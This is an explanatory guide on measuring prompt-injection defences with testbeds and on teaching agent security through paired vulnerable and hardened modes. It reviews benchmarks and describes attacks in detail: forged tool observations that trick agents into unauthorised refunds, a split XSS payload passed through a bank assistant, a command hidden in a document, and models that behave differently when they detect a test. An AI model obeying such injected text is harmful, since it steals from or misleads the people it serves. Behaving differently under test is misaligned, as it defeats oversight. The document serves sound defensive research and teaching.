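One successful attack disproves a claim of complete protection. If the shop's developer says that no product review can trigger a forbidden refund, a single review that does so proves her wrong, however many others failed. But 100 failed attacks would not confirm her claim, because the next one may work.

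A successful attack also disproves the claim only for the configuration tested. *INFUSE* (2026) tried indirect injections that had worked on one coding agent against two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI. They worked less often, but some still succeeded. An attack that works in a testbed is therefore a good reason to test the live product, though it may fail there.

The risk to a deployment depends heavily on how often people attack it, which no testbed measures. If 12% of attempts on the live shop would succeed, the shop should expect about one successful attack a year from ten attempts, and 1,200 from 10,000. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about a developer's report on its own agents, which showed that they failed in particular tests but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

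### Common simplifications

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 19 papers that describe 18 testbeds. In these testbeds, an LLM attacks ordinary computers and websites, so the success rates don't measure how well LLM applications resist attack. However, testbeds for LLM applications share many of these testbeds' design problems.

The median testbed had 15 tasks, and the median experiment ran each model five times. All but two of the testbeds targeted single machines rather than networks. All of them set separate puzzles, with no defender to notice the attack and respond. These choices make results easier to repeat and score, but real attacks often need several steps that depend on each other, and one failed step can crash the target. Happe and Cito recommend including some of these complications in testbeds.

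### Older and weaker models

A testbed that runs an old model usually overstates how often attacks would succeed today. *AgentDyn* used a standard attack that presents the attacker's request as an important message. It succeeded 37.8% of the time against GPT-4o with no defence, but 5.0% against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. *AgentDyn* nevertheless based its main analysis on older models, because newer ones were probably trained on this attack.

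The choice of model can also exaggerate a defence's benefit. Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4o by about ten percentage points, but no defence could cut it by more than one point on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Attacks can fail because the model is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. This may explain why Llama 3.3 70B had an attack success rate of only 11.9%, since it also completed just 10% of ordinary tasks.

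The builder can check for both problems by repeating the test with the exact model in the deployment. She should also try the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, as in AgentDojo.

### Planted flaws

Flaws planted for a lesson make the baseline unusually weak, so they tend to exaggerate both the attack success rate and the benefit of the repair. They can also hide other weaknesses. Happe's team first tested LLMs as attackers on a practice machine with several flaws, and the models kept using the same simple ones. The team later built a separate machine for each class of flaw. In the shop, testers who find a supplier's password in the system prompt have little reason to look for a gap in the refund rules, so the gap may seem harmless. The builder can remove the planted flaws one at a time and let the testers attack what remains.

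### Simple tools and tidy data

When a testbed's tasks are too predictable, a defence can block anything unexpected without losing much useful work. *AgentDyn* reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading a tool's result. For example, an agent asked to pay a named bill can plan to open the file and then send the money before it has read anything.

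All 60 of *AgentDyn*'s tasks require replanning. They cover shopping, daily life and the software-sharing site GitHub, and combine with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. Each task also contains a harmless instruction that the agent must follow, such as a checkout page telling it to fetch a verification code from the user's email. The tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. These are some of the results, in per cent, with GPT-4o in every row except the last:

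| Defence | Ordinary-task success | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Tool Filter (selects tools before work starts) | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| DRIFT (makes a plan, then checks departures from it) | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL (turns the request into a fixed program) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
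| Meta SecAlign 70B (a model trained to resist injection) | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |

PIGuard often mistook helpful instructions for attacks. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the user's request but were needed later. When PromptGuard2 detected an injection, it threw away the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed, and task success under attack fell to 20.8%. Meta SecAlign kept most of its usefulness, but its attack success rate was 9.0%, compared with 1.9% in AgentDojo.

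CaMeL's zeros may not carry over to a real deployment. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on these tasks because the defence needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks. A company that wrote those policies might get better results.

Simplified data can also make attacks look too easy. In one AgentDojo task, the attacker's text is in the main content of a website belonging to Dora, who is not an attacker. *AgentDyn* allows injected text only in a web page's advertising space, which an outsider could buy.

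The shop's builder should be able to name, for each place she puts an attack, someone who could realistically write there. To check that the defences leave the assistant usable, she can collect real customer requests, remove personal details, and make sure the sample includes jobs whose next step depends on what a tool returns.

### Missing users and monitoring

A testbed may overstate the damage an attack would do in a real deployment. Agents in *AgentDyn* often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the researchers told them to finish every task without asking. This made automated testing possible but removed a chance for the user to notice an attack. A live shop may also have fraud alerts and limits on outbound connections. *INFUSE* sent stolen data to fake servers, and notes that the harm in production would depend on the deployment's outbound controls.

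People can also make an attack worse. A customer may approve a payment without reading it, and an employee who opens a hostile conversation becomes a new target. Happe and Cito add that real networks have background activity, including users who regularly do insecure things, which an attacker can exploit.

The best check is a rehearsal on a copy of the live system, with the usual staff and alerts but simulated money. The builder counts how many attacks somebody stops before a payment goes out, and how many succeed only because a person helped them.

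### Test cases that the model knows

Happe and Cito expect public testbeds to end up in LLM training data. An LLM that attacks a familiar testbed may reproduce a memorized solution, which makes it look more capable than it is. When the LLM is part of the target, familiarity with the testbed probably makes it look safer than it is, because it may refuse a well-known attack but comply with a new one that has the same goal.

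In *AgentDyn*, new attacks written for the tasks raised the attack success rate from 0.9% to 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 5.0% to 5.6% against GPT-5.1. Either the models' familiarity with the old attack mattered little, or the new attacks were also weak. The developers lean towards the second explanation and acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models.

The shop's builder can generate new names, order numbers and wording for each test and compare the results with those from the published version. Happe and Cito also suggest planting canary strings in the testbed and its documentation. If a model can complete one from memory, its training data probably included the testbed.

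A model may also detect that it is being tested, even in a test it has never seen. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, warns that test results can mislead if models detect cues that they are being tested and change their behaviour. The `.test` addresses that keep the shop's testbed safe may be one such cue. To find out, the builder can rerun some attacks inside the closed network, using ordinary-looking addresses on domains she owns.

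### Attacks that the testbed leaves out

Leaving a class of attack out of a test usually makes a defence look stronger, because untested attacks can't raise the attack success rate. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed five benchmarks and found that all used ready-made attack templates that ignored the details of the task. Most injections in such tests tell the agent to do something unrelated to its task, such as change a password while it pays a bill.

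*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's own task. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts the amount at $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to pay a refund, so the attacker only needs to change the amount it pays.

The researchers define an attack by authority. A buyer may say why she wants a refund, but her evidence has no authority to set the amount. They built 90 cases in three simulated settings (office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes) and wrote 1,343 attacks, each of which misleads the agent in one of six ways. Another 90 attacks combine several ways. They ran all of these on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. The table shows the average attack success rates, in per cent:

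| What the attacker's text does | No defence | DRIFT's isolator | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the larger refund | 15.0 | 2.4 | 12.4 |
| Invents a rule that requires it | 21.2 | 5.4 | 18.6 |
| Warns of bad consequences if the agent pays less | 13.7 | 2.7 | 12.0 |
| Claims that the system can't pay less | 19.0 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| Misinterprets the amount on the record | 12.4 | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| States a false amount as fact | 18.6 | 12.1 | 18.1 |

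DRIFT's isolator removes suspicious instructions from tool results. A tester who used only direct requests would find that it cut attack success by 84%, from 15.0% to 2.4%, but would miss that it cut success by only 35% when the attacks were false statements of fact. The difference remained after the researchers rewrote the attacks to make them harder to detect, so it probably doesn't depend on a few suspicious words.

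Progent limits which tools the agent may call and with what values. It did little here because the attacks use tools that the task needs. In a sample of runs on GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent blocked eight of the agents' 116 tampered calls. It also lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks from 95.3% to 74.9%.

CaMeL allowed 1.3% of attacks but completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, even with policies that Zhang and colleagues had written for it. Missing policies therefore probably don't fully explain its failure in *AgentDyn*.

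The rates could be too low for a live system because every user request named the record or procedure that should determine the decision, and real users are rarely that clear. They could also be too high, since the testbed paired every attack with a task that reached the relevant decision, whereas an attacker in a real marketplace might plant false evidence that the agent never uses.

In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more recent models and a different kind of change. They started from a correct answer or action and generated instructions to make it slightly wrong, or harmful. For example, if the user wants an announcement for a 10 a.m. workshop, the attack might ask for the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. The comparison attacks had fixed goals, usually unrelated to the user's task. The researchers gave each type of attack three attempts per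 test case and did not adapt the attacks to particular models.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded, for four of the seven models. The document tasks come from ten datasets and include answering questions and writing summaries.

| Model | Documents: fixed goal | Documents: wrong answer | Documents: harmful change | AgentDojo: fixed goal | AgentDojo: wrong action | AgentDojo: harmful change |
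|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 21.5 | 5.2 |

Someone who tested only fixed goals on the document tasks would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted almost everything. But the 33% figure includes many wrong answers that would do little damage, so it overstates the rate of serious harm. The AgentDojo comparison is less exact because its attacks were scored differently. A new attack counted as a success if it produced a matching tool call, while the fixed goals used the benchmark's own checks on the simulated environment. On the document tasks, a model judge scored all three types and agreed with human reviewers on 91% to 93% of a sample.

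To look for missing attack classes in the shop, the builder can list every decision the assistant makes and, for each one, everyone who could put text in front of it, then write an attack for each combination. For example, a review containing a made-up, generous refund policy would probably get past a filter that looks for commands, but the payment service's price check should still reject the inflated refund.

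### A simulated bank and a real one

In a banking task from AgentDojo, the user asks for a recurring payment of the amount she usually pays for Spotify. The agent looks through her recent transactions, one of which has the attacker's text in its subject line. Gong and colleagues used this task to test whether the agent could be led to schedule a payment of 51 instead of 50. A program checks the tool call and its values.

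Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw in a real business bank's assistant that an attacker could reach through the same kind of text. The bank's website treated the assistant's replies as web-page code without first making that code harmless, so any script an attacker got into a reply would run in the customer's browser while she was logged in. This old type of flaw is called cross-site scripting, or XSS.

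The tester first asked the assistant to add a payee whose name contained web-page code. An input filter blocked a well-known form of script but missed a rarer one, and the tester had a harmless script running within two minutes. The tester then put the attack in an invoice, as white text on a white background, and in the references of two one-cent transfers. Because payment references allow only 140 characters and exclude the symbols that web-page code needs, the tester split the script between the two references, replaced the forbidden symbols, and included instructions for the model to reconstruct it.

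A testbed could reproduce some parts of this failure, but others depended on the bank:

| Part of the failure | Could a testbed reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Hostile text arrives in a payment reference | Yes, with the real limits on length and characters |
| The model reassembles the script | Yes, but the success rate depends on the bank's model and system prompt |
| The filter misses the rarer form | Only with the bank's filter or a close copy |
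| The website runs the script | Yes, with a browser and the same display code |
| The script acts as the logged-in customer | Yes, with a simulated account, but the real account system determines what it can do |
| Extra login checks stop a theft | Only on the live system or an accurate copy |
| An employee's screen also runs the script | Only with the bank's support software |

AgentDojo would miss the central failure because it has no web page to run the script. If the agent made no wrong tool call and left every balance unchanged, AgentDojo would count the attack as unsuccessful. The shop testbed could detect the failure because its vulnerable mode displays replies as a web page.

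Positive Security's script only read the tester's own email address, but the tester believed that extra login checks were the only remaining barrier to emptying the account. In the video of the transfer attack, the tester repeated some of the instructions in the chat to avoid sending more strange payments through a live bank. The video therefore doesn't show that an innocent question would have been enough for the attack to work. The bank forwarded one conversation to an employee, but the tester did not check whether the code would run on the employee's screen.

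This is strong evidence that the attack could work on a live system, but it doesn't show how often anyone tried it or how many other banks have the flaw. The tester reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, and two days later the bank said it should now be fixed. In a quick retest, the replies no longer ran the code. The fix changed ordinary display code, so a testbed builder could compare the assistant before and after the fix without changing the model.

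### A worked report

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that security claims come with task and attack results, model and software versions, permissions, the computing budget and the trust boundary, which separates what the application trusts from what an attacker can control. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, includes scripts that calculate Wilson intervals and run McNemar's test. The shop's report below follows both examples. Its model and results are all invented.

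| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Shop assistant, code version 14, with simulated customers and payments |
| Model | ExampleModel 2, version of 1 September 2026, temperature 0, at most 15 tool calls per task |
| Vulnerable mode | All three defences off |
| Hardened mode | Input filter, stricter system prompt and payment checks on |
| Permissions | Read orders and request refunds; no email or web access |
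| Trust boundary | Attackers can post reviews and chat as customers; they can't edit orders, policies or the system prompt |
| Attacker's goal | A refund that the shop's rules forbid, confirmed in the payment records |
| Fixed attacks | 100 injections in reviews, each run once per mode |
| Fixed-attack successes | Vulnerable: 60 of 100 (95% interval 50.2% to 69.1%). Hardened: 12 of 100 (7.0% to 19.8%) |
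| Paired comparison | 50 attacks stopped working and two started working (McNemar p < 0.001) |
| Ordinary tasks completed | Vulnerable: 95 of 100 (88.8% to 97.8%). Hardened: 83 of 100 (74.5% to 89.1%) |
| Adaptive attacks | 20 testers per mode, 200 attempts each. Vulnerable: all 20 succeeded. Hardened: 13 of 20 succeeded (43% to 82%) |
| Not tested | False claims about refund policy, scripts in replies, other models, live staff and fraud alerts |

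The successes in the hardened mode disprove any claim of complete protection. The paired results support a claim about the three defences together, but not about any one of them. The report has no evidence about the company's booking assistant, and it can't give the live shop's risk because nobody knows how often people will attack it or how many attacks staff will stop. The builder could publish this claim:

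> In this testbed, turning on three defences reduced the number of successful review injections from 60 to 12 out of 100, and the number of ordinary tasks completed from 95 to 83 out of 100. Thirteen of 20 testers still obtained a forbidden refund within 200 attempts.

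## Teaching attack and repair with the two modes

A student can get the vulnerable shop assistant to reveal another customer's order in a few minutes, perhaps with a prompt she copied from the internet. To find the same mistake in an application she has never seen, she has to know why the prompt worked. A lesson can use both modes to teach this if most of the marks go to explanation and repair.

### One lesson from prediction to regression test

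Suppose the lesson is about the shop's order tool, which checks who owns an order only in the hardened mode. The marks below are one reasonable way to split the grade.

| Step | What the student hands in | What earns the marks | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict where the application can fail | A sketch of the request path with the likeliest weak points, written before any attack | A reason for each that names what the attacker controls | 10 |
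| Attack the vulnerable mode | The message, the log and the leaked order | Somebody else can repeat the leak | 10 |
| Trace the cause | The line of code that allowed it | The explanation follows the data from the message to the tool | 20 |
| Switch to the hardened mode and repeat the attack | Five runs per mode of the same attack and of one ordinary request | A log entry shows what stopped the attack | 10 |
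| Inspect the changed code | A paragraph on what the new code does | It explains why the code works and what it still allows | 15 |
| Repair a fresh flaw | New code for a refund tool that accepts any amount | Forbidden refunds fail and proper ones go through | 20 |
| Add a regression test | An automatic test of that repair | It fails on the old code and passes on the new | 15 |

A wrong prediction can still earn full marks if the reasoning is good. The attack earns only ten marks because a student can copy it. When a student traces the cause, "the model obeyed the attacker" is too vague because it is true of most attacks and doesn't identify what to change.

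The code she inspects may differ by a single line. Both modes contain the first line here, and only the hardened mode contains the second:

`order = find_order(order_id)`

`if order.customer_id != session.customer_id: refuse()`

The session is the server's record of who logged in, and the model can't write to it. In a good answer, the student adds that this line doesn't limit the size of a refund. The student then repairs that flaw without a finished version to copy.

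A regression test repeats an old attack after every change to the code, so that a later edit can't bring the flaw back unnoticed. For the refund tool, the test should use a scripted reply that requests a forbidden refund every time. The test should also request a proper refund, or a tool that refuses everything will pass. The teacher can mark the test by checking that it passes a correct repair and fails three other versions of the tool: the flawed one, one that refuses everything, and one that blocks only the exact amount used in class.

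The 2026 lab from the Tools in Data Science course, *Red-Team Your Own LLM API*, also has students write regression tests. Its sample test sends a list of injections and checks that no reply contains a fake key or the words "system prompt". But students delete the key from the prompt as their first repair, and after that the key check will probably pass even if every other defence breaks. The check for "system prompt" fails on harmless refusals such as "I can't share my system prompt".

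### Forged steps in an agent's loop

WithSecure Labs' *Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent* (2023) is a practice chatbot that looks up a user's transactions. The company adapted it from a challenge it wrote for the security conference BSides London 2023. The agent works in a loop called ReAct, short for "reason and act".

1. The model writes a thought, and with it an action, which is the name of a tool and its input in a fixed format.
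2. A program called the executor finds the action in the model's text and runs the tool.
3. The executor adds the result to the prompt, labelled "Observation", and calls the model again.
4. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer.

The prompt also contains the user's message, and the labels are ordinary text that anybody can type. WithSecure Labs demonstrates the consequence with a bookshop assistant running on GPT-4. The shop refunds an order only if it is more than two weeks old and still unshipped. The system prompt tells the model to look up the date with a tool and never rely on the user for it.

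A customer asked on 4 October for a refund on a book she had ordered on 27 September. Below her request, she typed a fake call to the date tool and a fake result, 30 November. The model predicts its next words from everything in the prompt, so it acted as if it had already checked the date and skipped the real check. In a second test, a forged order list showed a delivered $7.99 book as unshipped and priced at $7,000.99, and the assistant refunded the larger sum.

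An attacker can also forge only the action. WithSecure asked the model to repeat text that contained a refund action in the right format. Once the model had written it, the executor treated it like any other action.

Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent has two flags to find. For the first, the learner gets another user's transactions. For the second, she forges a user ID containing SQL, and the agent passes it to a tool that queries the database. Ordinary code can limit the harm in all of these cases:

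| What the attacker forges | What the model then requests | What the code should do |
|---|---|---|
| A later date | A refund that isn't due | Take the date from the server's clock |
| An order with a false price and status | $7,000.99 for a $7.99 book | Read the price and status from the database |
| Another person's user ID | That person's transactions | Take the ID from the login session |
| A user ID containing SQL | A query that also fetches a password | Take the ID from the session and use a parameterised query |

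This code works without having to detect a forgery. The model may still request the $7,000.99, but the refund tool looks up the order itself and rejects the request. WithSecure recommends leaving the user ID out of the tool's inputs or checking it against the session. The assistant can still tell a customer something false, because the permission checks don't cover its replies.

The project's introduction describes only the vulnerable chatbot, so a teacher who wants both modes has to write the hardened one. The design is also three years old, and many newer agents receive tool calls in a separate field instead of parsing them from text. That probably makes this exact forgery harder, but the checks work with either design.

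A document can carry the same forgery. In *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum*, Feng and Baker-Robinson (2025) give students an agent with one tool that searches documents and another that runs commands on the computer. A document about the Pokémon Bulbasaur lists the creature's abilities under the label "Action", which the agent also uses for its tool calls. One of the abilities is a command that fetches a web page with the program curl. When a user asks what Bulbasaur can do, the agent runs the command and then reports that Bulbasaur's abilities are Growl, Tackle and Curl.

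### FinBot and ProdBot

DVWA's levels put different defences around the same function. FinBot and ProdBot, two practice targets for attacks on agents, are organised differently.

FinBot is a capture-the-flag game from OWASP set in a simulated financial company. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* describes a version that focuses on goal manipulation, where an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, text in a supplier's file might lead an invoice agent to prioritize fast payment over fraud checks. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted tools gives little protection against this.

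The version in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) has agents that register suppliers, look for fraud, process invoices and send messages. A supplier's malicious data can reach the administrators' agents and other customers of the platform. Players can also take the administrator's role and connect tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools, to see how a tampered tool description changes what a trusted agent does. Players have to trace a piece of business data from its author to each agent that later acts on it.

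ProdBot is a deliberately vulnerable assistant that runs in a programmer's terminal. GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* sets the same goal at all five levels, which is to read a file called `password.txt`. Each level gives the assistant something new:

| Level | What ProdBot gains | What the learner has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commands inside a restricted folder | Can a command reach outside the folder? |
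| 2 | A simulated web | Can a page give the assistant instructions? |
| 3 | MCP tool servers | What can each tool read and change? |
| 4 | Installed skills and a lasting memory | Who wrote the skill, and what is left over from earlier sessions? |
| 5 | Six agents working together | Does one agent check what another passes on? |

The questions in the last column are inferences, because GitHub doesn't disclose the actual flaws. ProdBot teaches that every new capability opens another route to the same secret. But getting stuck at level 3 doesn't show a player that a defence works, because the assistant's capabilities change between levels 2 and 3. After each level, a teacher could ask students which single permission they would remove and what ordinary work the assistant could then no longer do.

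GitHub's announcement of the new season describes the player's mission only as an attack. In the previous season, announced in GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security*, players attacked a language model and then fixed it, which is closer to a lesson with two modes.

### Three courses

Linköping University's *Web Security Lab* (2020) has students read a repair after they attack DVWA. They open the vulnerable code, display all four levels side by side and explain how the "impossible" level stops the attack. They have to say what the functions it calls do and why that works, not just list them.

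In the lab's best question, students have to explain why one of the impossible level's two defenses against password guessing is a bad idea in a real product. They are given the hint that every request starts a new process and that the operating system limits how many can run. The answer is presumably the delay after a failed login. An attacker who sends thousands of wrong passwords at once could fill the server with waiting processes, so that nobody can log in. Students thus learn that a repair can introduce a new weakness, even at the most secure level.

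Feng and Baker-Robinson's course ran at Portland State University in spring and autumn 2024. Its exercises on agents begin with an agent that can send any SQL to a database, and students see it delete a table on request. They then work with a restricted agent whose only tool runs one fixed query, which fetches the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for a username of letters and digits. The restriction blocks the deletion, and students learn to replace a general tool with a narrow one.

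The restricted agent would also make a good exam question. The published code doesn't check who is asking, so any user can request anyone's password hash. It also still pastes the username into the query and relies on the letters-and-digits rule to keep SQL out, where a parameterised query would be safer.

In *Red-Team Your Own LLM API*, students build the weak service themselves in the first 45 minutes of a four- to five-hour lab. They write at least 12 attacks, including at least three indirect injections hidden in a web page. They add defences in a set order, starting with removing secrets from the system prompt and restricting the tools. They hand in the code for both modes, a record of the attacks before and after the defences were added, a table showing which layer stopped which attacks, the tests, and 200 words on the attack hardest to stop.

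The quality of the attacks and the evidence about layers are each worth 25% of the marks, the regression tests 20%, and limiting what the service can do and an honest write-up 15% each. Students who build the service know where its data goes, so they have less tracing to do. However, they get less practice reading other people's code, which most security reviewers have to do.

### What the studies measured

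Many studies of hands-on security teaching ask students how they feel about it. *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom* (Heverin) reports on 12 pupils who spent several weeks in autumn 2025 testing prompt injections. Their average confidence that they could do this rose from 1.08 to 4.75, presumably out of 5. The study had no control group, and pupils who had barely heard of prompt injection would probably feel more confident after almost any lesson on it.

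Ferrara and Sami (2026), in *SYNAPSE*, tested a tutoring website with a deliberately vulnerable shop. The 19 participants rated their engagement at 4.2 out of 5, and their confidence in dealing with web vulnerabilities rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Only three finished the security tasks. All three chose the right repairs, but the site points out each flaw, so the tasks didn't test whether they could find one. In *CyberSecurity Challenges* (2021), 81 people from industry and 14 from a university rated attack and defence exercises. They rated both types highly, and considered the defence exercises somewhat more suitable for teaching secure coding.

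Students' self-ratings can look less impressive when compared with those of a control group. *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes InjectEd, a system that inserts known kinds of flaws into students' own code. In a study of 71 students, those who used InjectEd reported significantly less confusion than the control group. They also rated their understanding, confidence and ability to recognise and fix flaws slightly higher, but those differences were not statistically significant.

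Counting solved challenges doesn't measure learning either. In *Hands-On Training Framework for Prompt Injection Exploits in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had ten teams attack a set of chatbots for seven hours. The teams sent 1,126 queries, and the flags stayed secret in 88.8% of cases, a figure that describes the platform rather than what the teams learned. A team could solve one of the challenges without any prompt injection, because the chatbot answers "higher" or "lower" to guesses at a number and reveals the flag when somebody guesses 17.

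In *Cyber Security Training 2.0*, Huber, Kohlegger and colleagues randomly assigned 28 people to a theory lesson on SQL injection or to the same lesson plus practical exercises, and tested their knowledge before and after. The average gain was 5.86 points with the exercises and 2.21 without. The effect size r was 0.726, and researchers usually call anything above 0.5 large.

Those gains can't come from the test as the paper describes it, because its maximum score is five points. The original study also covered cross-site scripting, so the scores may combine two tests. The practical group did the exercises in addition to everything the other group did, so extra time may explain part of the difference.

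The result most relevant to new applications is weaker. On a question about an unfamiliar situation, the practical group gained 0.786 points and the theory group 0.643 (p = 0.286). These averages are consistent with two groups of 14, which would mean the practical group gained only two more points in total. One multiple-choice question is also a very rough measure of whether somebody can find a flaw in new software.

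Mink's (2009) doctoral thesis at Mannheim, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit*, compared a course emphasising attacks with one emphasising defences. Both combined theory with practical work, and the final test assessed the security flaws participants found. Participants in the attack course tended to do better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Mink called for more data. The abstract of *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) mentions the tendency without this caution.

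None of these studies isolates the benefit of paired modes. To do so, a researcher would need two groups that spend the same time on the same vulnerable application and learn about the same defences. One group could switch the defences on and repeat its attacks, while the other would only read about the defences. Both groups would then look for and repair flaws in an application new to them.

Such a study needs more people than most of these had.

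To have a five-in-six chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between the groups, a researcher needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.97)² / d²

people in each group. For half a standard deviation, that is about 69 per group. With 14 per group, the difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations, so a study that small would probably miss a moderate benefit.

A teacher can still test her own class on an unfamiliar application. For the shop lesson, this might be a booking assistant with different tools, where the injection arrives in a calendar note. She prepares two such applications and tests every student on one before the lesson and the other afterwards. Half the class takes them in the reverse order, so that any difference in difficulty cancels out. Students earn marks for finding the flaw, explaining it and repairing it without breaking ordinary bookings.

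### Memorised payloads

The introduction to Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent includes working solutions for both flags. A student who pastes them in solves the challenge but may learn only that the text works. She will be stuck when an agent uses different labels, and may conclude that the agent is secure.

The teacher can change the labels, tool names and user IDs before class, so the printed solutions fail and students have to adapt them. She can also ask each student to predict which small change to the prompt would stop the attack, and then try it.

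Another remedy is to score attacks against more than one target, so that an attack that works on only one program earns few points. In *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, 75 students wrote defensive programs, then wrote attack programs to find bugs in the whole class's defences. In the shop lesson, the teacher could run every student's attacks against every student's repaired refund tool.

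### The belief that the hardened mode is safe

When the hardened mode refuses an attack that worked in the vulnerable mode, a student may wrongly take this as proof that the application is now secure, though she has tested only one attack.

*Red-Team Your Own LLM API* marks students on the expectation that they can't fully stop prompt injection. A correct answer says so and shows that limits on the service make the remaining attacks harmless. A student who claims to have solved the problem is marked wrong. However, "harmless" overlooks misleading replies, which these attacks can still cause.

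A teacher can also leave a known gap in the hardened mode and give marks for finding it. For instance, the shop's order check does not protect against a review that contains a made-up, generous returns policy.

Students probably learn most from seeing their own defence fail. *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* describes a three-part assignment. Students first write a reference monitor, a program that checks each request against a security rule. They then attack one another's monitors. Finally, each student receives a classmate's attack that got past the student's own monitor.

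### Whether to teach attacks

Students may use what they learn to attack real products. Withholding the attack prompts does little to prevent this, because anybody can find them online. A good lesson teaches students how to find flaws in applications nobody has written about, which is more useful to an attacker than the prompts. People who support such lessons therefore have to argue that they help those who build and repair software more than they help attackers.

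There is a reasonable case for this. A developer who has never seen a forged observation may well think that a strict system prompt protects her refund tool. Over half the marks in the shop lesson are for tracing, reading and repairing code, which an attacker without access to the code can't do. *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (2019) goes further and argues that attack and defence courses teach the same core concepts, and that attacks are the best way to teach them. Mink's comparison was inconclusive, so it doesn't establish the second claim.

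Heverin reports that pupils became more aware of ethical questions, based on what they wrote and said during the course. That is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about what they did later.

Teachers can enforce clear limits on targets more easily than good intentions. *Red-Team Your Own LLM API* allows students to attack only their own service and treats testing anyone else's as unauthorised. At Linköping, students could reach another group's copy of DVWA by changing a number in the address, and the instructions warn that doing so without consent may lead to suspension from the university's computers.

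The target also determines what a successful attack produces. Heverin's pupils tried to get hosted models to write keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. A shop testbed on a closed network gives students similar practice in getting past a model's instructions, but those who succeed get only a fake discount code.
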